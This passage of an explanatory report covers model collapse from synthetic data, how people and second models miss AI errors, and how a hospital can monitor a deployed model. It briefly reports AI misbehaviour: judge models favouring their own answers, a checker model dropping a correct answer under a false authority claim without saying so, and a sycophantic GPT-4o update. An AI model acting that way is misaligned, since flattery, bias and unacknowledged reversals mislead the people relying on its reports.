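E is the average squared difference between the model's predictions and the true rule's, σ² is the variance of the noise, and d is the number of inputs.

When each new batch of data replaces the last, every generation adds its full sampling error to the errors it inherits. When the batches accumulate instead, the tenth batch makes up only a tenth of the data when it is added, so its noise moves the weights a tenth as far and adds a hundredth as much to the squared error.

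The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's. In one variant, each model learns only from its predecessor's output, but has as many cases to learn from as it would under accumulation.

| Generation | Replacement | Replacement with growing data sets | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

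When data accumulates, the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.645) times the first model's error, even though real cases make up only 0.1% of the data by generation 1,000. In the other two loops, the error grows without limit.

However, a bounded error is a modest success. With one real batch and 99 synthetic ones, the error is 63% higher than the first model's, whereas 100 real batches would have cut it to about a hundredth of the first model's.

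Gerstgrasser and colleagues also pretrained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Every generation started from an untrained model. The loss on held-out stories rose in every set-up with replacement, but stayed level or fell with accumulation. By the eighth generation of replacement, the largest model was producing nonsense such as "Grandma's possibilitant". Larger synthetic data sets slowed the decline in quality but didn't stop it.

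GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in this test were already synthetic, and stories for small children contain few rare facts to lose. The researchers' test on photographs of faces is less reassuring. The error rose much more slowly with accumulation than with replacement, and the generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses. Keeping the real data prevented late collapse but did not fully prevent early collapse.

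### Strong model collapse

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest case that keeping real data isn't enough to prevent collapse. It proves that, under certain conditions, even a small fixed share of synthetic data eventually stops a model from improving as its training set grows.

Suppose a hospital trains a program to predict length of stay, and 10% of its records come from a model that makes every stay two days too long. The program will learn to predict stays that are 0.2 days too long. Collecting ten times as many records won't help if 10% of them still come from the model.

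For N training examples, of which a share p is synthetic, the error is roughly

E ≈ σ²d/N + p²c²

where c² is the average squared difference between the synthetic answers and the real ones, leaving out random noise. In the example c² is 4, so p²c² is 0.04, the square of 0.2. More data shrinks the first term but not the second. The table assumes 100 inputs, with σ² and c² both equal to 1.

| Synthetic share | Error that more data can't remove | Examples needed before this error dominates |
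|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 30% | 0.09 | about 1,100 |

A 1% share does stop progress, but only after the model has become very accurate.

The theorems assume that:

- the model is a linear regression, or a simplified neural network in which only the final layer learns;
- the inputs follow bell curves, and are of the same kind in the real and synthetic data;
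- the real training data come from the same source as the test cases;
- the synthetic answers follow a different rule from the real ones, and the gap between the rules doesn't shrink as the data grow;
- the synthetic share stays fixed, and the model learns from all the data together.

They don't assume repeated training. One round is enough, so "collapse" here means something different from the gradual decline of successive models.

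The result is compatible with the accumulation theorem because the two groups ask different questions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error keeps rising from one generation to the next, while Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether it keeps falling as data are added. With accumulation the error does neither, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues can call the outcome a success even though Dohmatob and colleagues can call it a failure.

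The assumption of a fixed gap is the most doubtful one for real developers. If they generate each new batch with a better model, or remove errors from the batch, c² falls and so does the remaining error. The evidence from language models is also limited. Dohmatob and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on mixtures of original and generated children's stories, and even moderate amounts of generated text slowed its improvement. The researchers expected the improvement to plateau but did not observe this, although they did observe plateaus in small networks that recognise handwritten digits.

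The order of training also matters. Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, prove that the permanent error appears when a model trains on synthetic and real data mixed at random, but not when it trains on the synthetic data first and the real data afterwards. The real data gradually correct what the model learned from the synthetic data. If the synthetic data are good enough, this order can work better than using the real data alone. This proof, too, covers only linear regression.

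### Eight definitions of collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, which fall into three families:

- **Average error:** it rises at all, rises catastrophically, or grows without limit over the generations.
- **Range of output:** variety shrinks towards zero, whole categories vanish or blur together, rare cases disappear, or models produce things that real data would never contain.
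- **Value of data:** additional data improve the model less than they would have without synthetic data.

Researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same result shows collapse. In a 2023 experiment by Sina Alemohammad and colleagues, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who count it as collapse only if the error grows without limit, cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

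Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the research should be judged by how closely it matches what developers do. Training sets are growing. Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for its first Llama model and 15 trillion for Llama 3. Filtering is improving, and developers add synthetic text to the real text instead of replacing the real text with it. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore forecast that average error will not rise catastrophically or without limit. They also expect models to lose some rare cases, though they can't say how many or how quickly.

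They add that total collapse would take a very long time. In the frequency-table model, the expected number of generations before only one event remains is proportional to the size of the data set. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before that happened. Information about rare diseases could be lost much sooner, because the rarest events start to disappear in the first generation.

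Schaeffer also co-wrote the accumulation paper, so he isn't neutral in this dispute. But the forecast fits the face experiment well, where the average was preserved better than the details.

### Synthetic text in pretraining

The best test at a larger scale is *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), by Kang, Ardalani and colleagues. They trained more than 1,000 language models, with up to 3 billion parameters, using ordinary web pages and two kinds of synthetic text. For rephrased text, a model rewrote web pages in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. For textbook-style text, it wrote new chapters from a few keywords. They measured each trained model's loss on Wikipedia articles and 14 other kinds of English text.

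| Training text | Result compared with web pages alone |
|---|---|
| One third rephrased, two thirds web pages | Reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster with large amounts of data |
| Rephrased only | No faster |
| One third textbook-style, two thirds web pages | Better, but only after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two thirds textbook-style, one third web pages | Worse |
| Textbook-style only | Notably worse |

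Rephrased text therefore did no harm in these mixtures and often helped, but the results for textbook-style text partly match the predictions of collapse theory. This difference probably arises because a rewritten page keeps much of what a person wrote, including unusual facts, while a new textbook chapter contains only what the model can supply. Kang and colleagues note that the developers of Phi-4, a Microsoft model trained partly on textbook-style data, acknowledged limited factual grounding and a higher risk of hallucination.

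A more capable model didn't necessarily produce better training text. Pages rephrased by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were more useful than those rephrased by a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the 8-billion-parameter one, and its Wikipedia-style pages were worse.

The theorem of Dohmatob and colleagues assumes that the real training data match the test data, so these results don't disprove it. Here the real data were unfiltered web pages, and much of the test text was better written. Rewriting the pages also cleaned them up, so a developer who already filters web text carefully might gain less from it. The study covers a single round of training and reports average loss, so it can't show whether rare knowledge would survive several rounds.

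### Checking synthetic data before use

Average scores can also hide damage to particular skills. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, estimated a Llama model's skills in school mathematics before and after training on accumulated synthetic problems. The model improved at some of its stronger skills, such as problems about money, and got worse at some weak ones, such as algebra and scheduling. A model that generates its own training problems tends to produce the kinds it already handles well.

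Their remedy first uses the model's mistakes to identify its weak skills, then has the model write new problems on those skills. The model answers each problem several times, and the researchers keep the problems on which its plausible answers disagree moderately. Moderate disagreement suggests that a problem is neither too easy nor far beyond the model. A stronger model checks the answers before training.

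This method raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on four reasoning tests from 71.1% to 72.9%. Human-written data raised it to 71.9%, and a simpler way of generating problems raised it to 71.2%. The stronger model checked the answers for every method, so the comparison shows the benefit of choosing better problems, not of checking answers. It also doesn't show that a model can keep improving without outside help. Luo and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yunzhen Feng and colleagues as evidence that selecting data with a verifier can prevent collapse.

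A checker removes wrong answers but can't restore missing topics. If a model never writes about a rare disease, every summary it does write could pass the check.

### Models that learn from one another

The web contains text from many models, so a developer's training data will contain other companies' output as well as its own. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents this as a network in which an arrow from one model to another means the second learns from the first. A source is stable if it is real data or a model that no longer changes.

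They prove that a model collapses if any source that feeds it, directly or through other models, cannot be traced back to stable data. Suppose three models learn only from one another, and a fourth learns from doctors' notes and from one of the three. The fourth collapses too, even if 99% of its data come from the notes. A model that trains only on synthetic text can avoid collapse if all its sources trace back to stable data and none depends on a closed loop.

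Collapse here means that, as training rounds continue, a model's error becomes arbitrarily large compared with that of a model trained on the same amount of real data. This could take a long time. If 1% of the fourth model's data come from the closed loop, only about 0.01% of the loop's squared error passes to it. By the replacement formula, this inherited error would take roughly 10,000 rounds or more to match the sampling error of a single round. The theorem also assumes that models learn from fresh data each round and that data sets don't grow quickly.

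Major developers train on human text, so their models are not trained only on the output of earlier models. The findings on model collapse therefore give users more reason to ask where a small specialised model got its training data than to expect the largest models to fail.

### Machine-made text on the web

Estimates of how much web text is machine-written vary. In 2025 Dirk Spennemann counted words that ChatGPT tends to overuse and estimated that at least 30% of the text on active web pages was machine-written. The marketing company Graphite ran a detector on 65,000 English-language articles and found that about half of the new ones were machine-written by early 2025. Both methods produce errors, because people also use the words that ChatGPT overuses, and careful editing can hide the signs of machine writing.

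Schaeffer and colleagues cite a much smaller number: in early 2024, ChatGPT alone produced about one word for every thousand that people produced. These figures can all be roughly right, because people say or write most of their words in private, whereas a company can publish thousands of machine-written articles cheaply.

None of these estimates gives the share in a model's training data, because developers filter web text and add books, code and their own synthetic data. A more useful test is whether newer collections of training text produce worse models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of public text collections and model designs from 2019 to 2025. The newest collection let a model reach the same performance with a twelfth of the computation the oldest required. Improvements in model design reduced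 the computation by a factor of only 3.7.

So even if machine-made text did some damage, better selection and filtering more than made up for it. But the models were small, and the researchers tested them on fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, which are unlikely to reveal a loss of rare knowledge.

### What falling loss can show

The most direct evidence about the largest models comes from their developers. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the perplexity of the company's pretrained models since GPT-3.5, measured on its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the 13 models for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI.

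Cross-entropy loss, the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the annual fall in perplexity grew from 2% to 14%. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a curve for Anthropic's models, whose loss has also fallen over time.

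The acceleration may have an ordinary cause. In a comment on LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. Either way, the models are getting better at predicting this text, so they aren't collapsing in the sense of making larger average errors on it. Synthetic data could still have done harm that larger models and more computation outweighed. Kaplan also points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, so measuring it can't detect any narrowing at that stage.

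Code from one company contains almost nothing about rare diseases or minority dialects, and even a broader test could miss a model getting worse on them. Suppose one token in 1,000 of a test text concerns rare diseases, and a new model's loss on those tokens doubles from 3 to 6. The average loss would rise by only 0.003, and a week of improvement at OpenAI's recent rate would cancel that out. The damage would be obvious only if the developer measured the loss on rare diseases separately.

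## How well people and second models catch errors

Users can't fix a model's training, so most safety advice tells them to have a person check the output. Companies that deploy AI agents mostly do this too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues in which 74% of 86 systems in use relied mainly on human evaluation. In recent experiments, however, reviewers often missed more than half of the errors researchers had planted, and a second model tended to repeat some of the first one's mistakes.

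### Automation bias and rare errors

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output over their own judgement or other evidence. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) uses an established distinction between two kinds of error that result from this bias. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when a doctor doesn't notice that a summary leaves out kidney disease. In a commission error, a person gives up a correct judgement because the machine contradicts it, as when a doctor remembers that her patient has no allergies but avoids penicillin because the summary lists an allergy.

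People also pay less attention when errors are rare. According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), research on human monitoring shows that people detect a signal less often when it is rarer and when they have been watching longer.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed something similar in programming in *Looks Fine to Me*. They gave 36 people six tasks each with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code passed the checks provided but had a hidden fault. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 faults, and in 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

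Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the true gap could be much smaller, but the difference suggests that a visible failure makes people careful only briefly.

### How many errors get through

If a model produces N outputs, a share p of them are wrong, and reviewers catch a share d of the errors, then N × p × (1 − d) errors get through. The table uses invented catch rates for 10,000 outputs.

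| Wrong outputs | Share caught | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 80 | 20 |
| 0.5% | 40% | 20 | 30 |
| 0.1% | 40% | 4 | 6 |

The model makes a tenth as many errors in the last row as in the first, but the number that get through falls only to about a third. In the middle row, the model makes half as many errors as in the first, but more of them get through. To prevent that increase, reviewers would have to catch at least 60% of the errors at the middle row's error rate.

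The hospital, however, knows only about the errors that reviewers catch, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out. Those fall from 80 to 4, which would look to the hospital like a twentyfold improvement.

A lower catch rate isn't necessarily a lapse. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates how long a reviewer should check each output to minimise total time, including the time spent dealing with errors that get through. The longer she searches without finding anything, the less likely it is that an error remains. She should stop when the chance of a remaining error falls to

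q† = κ / (c − R)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there, c is the cost of an error that gets through and R is the cost of repairing one that she finds, all in minutes. If κ is 5 minutes and c − R is 5,000 minutes, q† is 0.1%.

| Wrong outputs | Best checking time | Share caught | Errors that get through per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23 minutes | 99% | 10 |
| 1% | 11.5 minutes | 90% | 10 |
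| 0.1% | none | 0% | 10 |

With a better model, this reviewer therefore spends less time checking but lets just as many errors through, until the model's error rate falls below 0.1%. The calculation assumes that each output has at most one important error and that the reviewer knows the true error rate. To be 95% sure that the rate is no higher than 0.1%, the hospital would have to check about 3,000 outputs and find no errors.

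Reviewers who trust a model too much work faster but miss more errors. In a small experiment, Lijo had an AI reviewer check the figures in AI-written briefs about companies. When the prompt gave a tenth of the true error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and the share of briefs that kept a wrong figure rose from zero to 22.5%. The experiment doesn't show how people would behave, but a long run of correct answers could also lead a doctor to underestimate a model's error rate.

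### Trials with deliberately wrong output

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Since only half of their cases had wrong advice, the loss on those cases was probably about 28 points. It might have been larger if everyone had consulted the model, but only about 70% of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician.

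All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The training didn't fully protect them, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training reduced the harm.

The results were worse for routine correspondence. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 model-written replies to patients, four of which contained errors. Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to correct the errors adequately, a catch rate of 25% to 35%. The doctors submitted 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without edits, yet 75% of them considered the drafts safe.

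Experienced radiologists are less likely to be misled by wrong suggestions, but they still make many errors when given them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues, who showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for the most experienced. These figures compare wrong advice with correct advice, not with no advice, so part of each drop may reflect the loss of useful help.

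Other studies found much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists examined cases with and without a model's help. Their accuracy got worse with the model in only 0.6% of observations, and improved more often than that. But the model was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations, so it had few chances to mislead them. In 12 of those 120 observations (10%), pathologists adopted its wrong answer and did worse.

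People don't always defer more to machines than to colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader checked a first opinion from either an AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8%) than with a person (85.0%), because the AI flagged more healthy women.

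*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which a classifier could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who had none. This suggests that the doctors with the chatbot didn't copy its assessments, but it doesn't show how they would have responded to a wrong one.

### What helps reviewers

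In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a way to reduce automation bias in 72 doctors with AI training. All of them could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained planted errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they saw both cues, the trial can't show which one helped.

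The colour of the light came from the average confidence rating of three models, which Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* lists as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The models rated errors that the researchers had inserted. They might be worse at spotting errors that a model makes by itself, especially errors they would also make.

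Doctors can also write down their own diagnosis before they look at the model's. There is little evidence that this improves accuracy. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But a written first judgement lets the hospital measure commission errors by counting how often wrong advice overturns a correct initial judgement, a proposal cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026).

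Making answers easier to check should help too. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to a machine when its output is harder to verify. In Lijo's model, halving the time needed to find an error halves the number that get through, from 10 to 5 per 10,000 in the example above. The hospital could display the relevant passage of the patient's notes beside each statement in a summary. The language model's own explanation is a poor substitute, because explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and can increase trust in a wrong answer.

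The hospital can measure the catch rate by planting known errors among the outputs, then removing any that reviewers miss before anyone acts on them. Suppose reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors and find 4 real ones. Their catch rate is about 40%, so there were probably about 10 real errors, and reviewers missed about 6 of them. With only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 54%, and the estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Finding planted errors may also keep reviewers alert, though the programming study suggests the effect would fade quickly.

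These checks work only if reviewers have enough time. If a hospital produces 10,000 summaries a month and each takes five minutes to check, it needs 833 hours of reviewers' time. With 400 hours, each summary gets 2.4 minutes. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of that difference is the time needed to repair the fault. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed.

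Reviewers could spend longer on each output if they checked only the doubtful ones, but this works only if the model's doubtful outputs are easy to pick out. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For both to reach the same reliability, people had to review 29.6% of one system's work and 39.2% of the other's.

### A second model as checker

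Having a second model check an answer costs far less than having a doctor check it. A program sends the second model the first model's answer, usually with the question and any source text, and instructs it to list errors or give a score. The checker can be a different model or the same one in a new conversation. If the checker finds a problem, the program can withhold the answer, send it back for correction or pass it to a person.

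Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of them. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% and missed 65 errors. The improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer, because the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. A small Gemini model was no better than Claude at reviewing Claude's work. Song's records of the Claude reviews were incomplete, so these results are only suggestive.

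Models also tend to favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote them. A model might rank its own answer highly because the answer is good, so the researchers compared its ranking with how the other seven ranked the same answer. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias remained when the researchers removed the scoring criteria, and revealing which model wrote each answer reduced it only slightly. A hospital comparing two suppliers' products should therefore not use either supplier's model as the only judge.

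A checker can also abandon a correct answer when it is given a confident false claim. Roy and colleagues showed Claude Opus 5 medical images with yes-or-no questions, then gave it a false finding that they attributed to a radiologist. It abandoned its correct answer in 10 of 13 cases, but in only 1 of 13 when the same kind of false finding came from a software tool. In one case it first described the normal domed shape of the diaphragm, then agreed with the radiologist that the dome was gone. Its explanation did not mention the change. The pilot was very small, and the two kinds of claim also differed in format, so the radiologist's authority may not be the cause. Still, a hospital that wants an independent second opinion should get it before showing the checker anyone else's conclusion.

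### When models make the same mistakes

Suppose a model gets 1% of answers wrong and a second model, working alone, would also get 1% wrong. If their failures are unrelated, both will be wrong in only 1% × 1% of cases, or 1 in 10,000. If they are related, the chance that both are wrong is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where p is each model's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their failures, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always together).

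| Correlation (ρ) | Cases per 10,000 in which both are wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 11 |
| 0.3 | 31 |
| 0.6 | 60 |
| 1 | 100 |

Even a weak correlation of 0.1 makes joint failure eleven times as common as the simple multiplication predicts.

Different models' errors are clearly correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. The overlap was greater for models from the same company, and also for more accurate models, even from different companies. As a result, a model used as a checker overestimates the accuracy of weaker models, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer.

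A majority vote among models doesn't reliably catch errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. People's errors seem to be less correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasting errors by three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

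A checker from another company does not necessarily make independent errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma model and a Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Combining models can still improve reliability, but in a study cited by *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), the gain was less than half of what would be expected if their errors were independent. A hospital can measure the overlap by giving both models cases with known answers and counting how often both get the same case wrong. Checking an answer by calculation or against the patient's notes avoids the errors the models share.

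A doctor who reviews output that a second model has passed faces the same problem. The remaining errors are probably the more plausible ones, so she may catch a smaller share of them than she would of all the first model's errors.

### Comparing the model with unaided people

A catch rate shows how many errors remain, but not whether patients would be better off without the model. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a system of simulated doctors that propose diagnoses, debate them and decide which questions to ask or tests to order. *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports that it correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult published cases. Doctors got 22% right without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On emergency department cases, the system got 80% right and doctors 47%.

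The doctors were generalists, and in practice specialists or teams would handle the hardest cases. The tests were also simulations, and *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that they did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital. Even so, the gap is too large to assume that a generalist's review would improve the system's answers.

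Reviewers can spoil right answers as well as fix wrong ones. When 83% of answers are right, review raises accuracy only if reviewers are at least five times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. When 99% are right, they must be more than 99 times as likely. In the example of 10,000 outputs with 100 errors, reviewers who fix 80 errors but spoil 1% of the 9,900 correct outputs add 99 new errors. That leaves 119 errors, 19 more than without review.

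This seems to happen in practice. Medical Economics reports that where AI alone outperformed people, adding a person to check its work significantly lowered performance. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than medical AI alone. The trial by Everett and colleagues found that doctors using AI did not automatically do better than AI alone, although they did do better than doctors using conventional resources.

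The result can be the opposite when the reviewers are better at the task than the machine. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* examined 86 instances in which most of the radiologists disagreed with an AI tool, and the radiologists were right in 76 of them. That figure leaves out any AI errors that most of the radiologists accepted. A hospital can check whether its own reviewers help by having specialists judge a sample of the answers the reviewers changed, then counting how many changes corrected an error and how many introduced one.

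## How to monitor a system over time

A hospital's tests measure its model's errors and biases, and how many errors its reviewers catch. These results can become outdated as different patients arrive, the supplier replaces the model, and new text, some of it written by the model, enters the records and documents that the model uses. The hospital therefore has to keep checking random samples of current cases, rerunning a fixed set of test cases, and tracking where its text comes from.

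### New kinds of cases

Helsedirektoratet distinguishes two ways new cases can come to differ from those a model learned from. In data drift the inputs change, for example when a hospital uses a model developed for younger patients on older ones. In concept drift the correct answer changes. If a new treatment weakened the link between age and diabetes, a model that relied on the old link would give misleading advice.

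Data drift takes little work to detect. The hospital can count its patients by age, language and department each month and compare the mix with the one it tested the model on. These counts won't reveal concept drift, so someone also has to compare the model's answers with current guidelines.

To estimate the current error rate, the hospital draws a random sample from all the month's outputs and has experts check every output in the sample. Complaints can't replace this check because they include only the errors that somebody noticed. If the experts find errors in 12 of 400 summaries, the estimated rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7% to 5.2%.

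### When the sample contains no errors

If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible with 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in a sample of more than 30 patients.

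If a check of 300 summaries finds no errors, the true error rate could still be 1%. At that rate, a hospital that produces 10,000 summaries a month would have about 100 with errors. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the hospital would need to check about 3,000 summaries and find no errors. If it found one error, it would need to check about 4,700 in total.

The rule assumes that the checkers catch every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of zero harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If checkers catch only a share d of the errors, the limit becomes 3/(n × d).

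| Cases checked, no errors found | Highest plausible rate if checkers catch every error | If they catch 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 7.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 2.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.25% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.025% |

Spreading the sample over a long period can hide a change. A hospital that checks 250 summaries a month will have checked 3,000 after a year, but each month's sample alone rules out only error rates above 1.2%. If the error rate rose in the last month, the eleven good months before it would make the rise harder to see in the full year's results.

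### Rare and severe cases

If one patient in 200 arrives with a possible stroke, a random sample of 3,000 summaries will include about 15 for these patients. Even if all 15 are correct, the error rate for stroke patients could be as high as 18%, although the error rate for the whole sample is low.

The hospital therefore needs a separate sample of stroke cases. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same practice in drug trials, where researchers apply the rule of three separately to age and sex groups. To bring the upper limit on the error rate for stroke patients down to 1%, experts have to check 300 stroke summaries and find no errors. At 10,000 summaries a month in total, the hospital would need six months to collect those 300, so it might do better to check every stroke summary as it comes in. It would need many more cases to show that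 the model performs worse for one group than another.

When one type of case is sampled separately, the overall error estimate must weight each type by its share of all cases. If stroke summaries make up 0.5% of all summaries, and experts find errors in 4% of them and 0.2% of the others, the overall rate is 0.005 × 4% + 0.995 × 0.2%, or about 0.22%. Averaging the two rates would give 2.1%, nearly ten times too high.

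### Why a better model can do one task worse

Suppose the old model gets 900 of 1,000 test cases right and the new one gets 930. The new model may have corrected 60 errors and introduced 30 new ones. Researchers call a case that goes from right to wrong a negative flip. The negative flip rate would then be 30 out of the 900 cases the old model got right, or 3.3%, even though accuracy rose by three percentage points.

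*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports a higher rate for a real update, in a task where models judged how relevant a document was to a search query. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with human judges more often than version 3.1, but it was wrong on 5.7% of the items that the older version had got right. The flips can affect very simple questions. In an example from *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026), a small Qwen model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and its successor chose the howler monkey.

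Updates are especially likely to disturb behaviour that nobody asked for. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) measured how well GPT-4o and Llama models met individual requirements before and after updates, and found worse performance in 22.9% of cases. Large drops were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt left unstated. For example, one 2024 update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to write answers that readers could skim. The invented hospital might never have asked in its prompt for allergies to go at the top of a summary, because the old model always put them there. Listing every requirement only partly solves the problem, because the models met each one less reliably as the list grew.

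The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 for excessive flattery shows how a developer can miss such a change. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update did well in most of the company's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no sycophancy test in its release process and launched the update anyway. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release, and the withdrawal took about 24 hours.

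### A fixed test set

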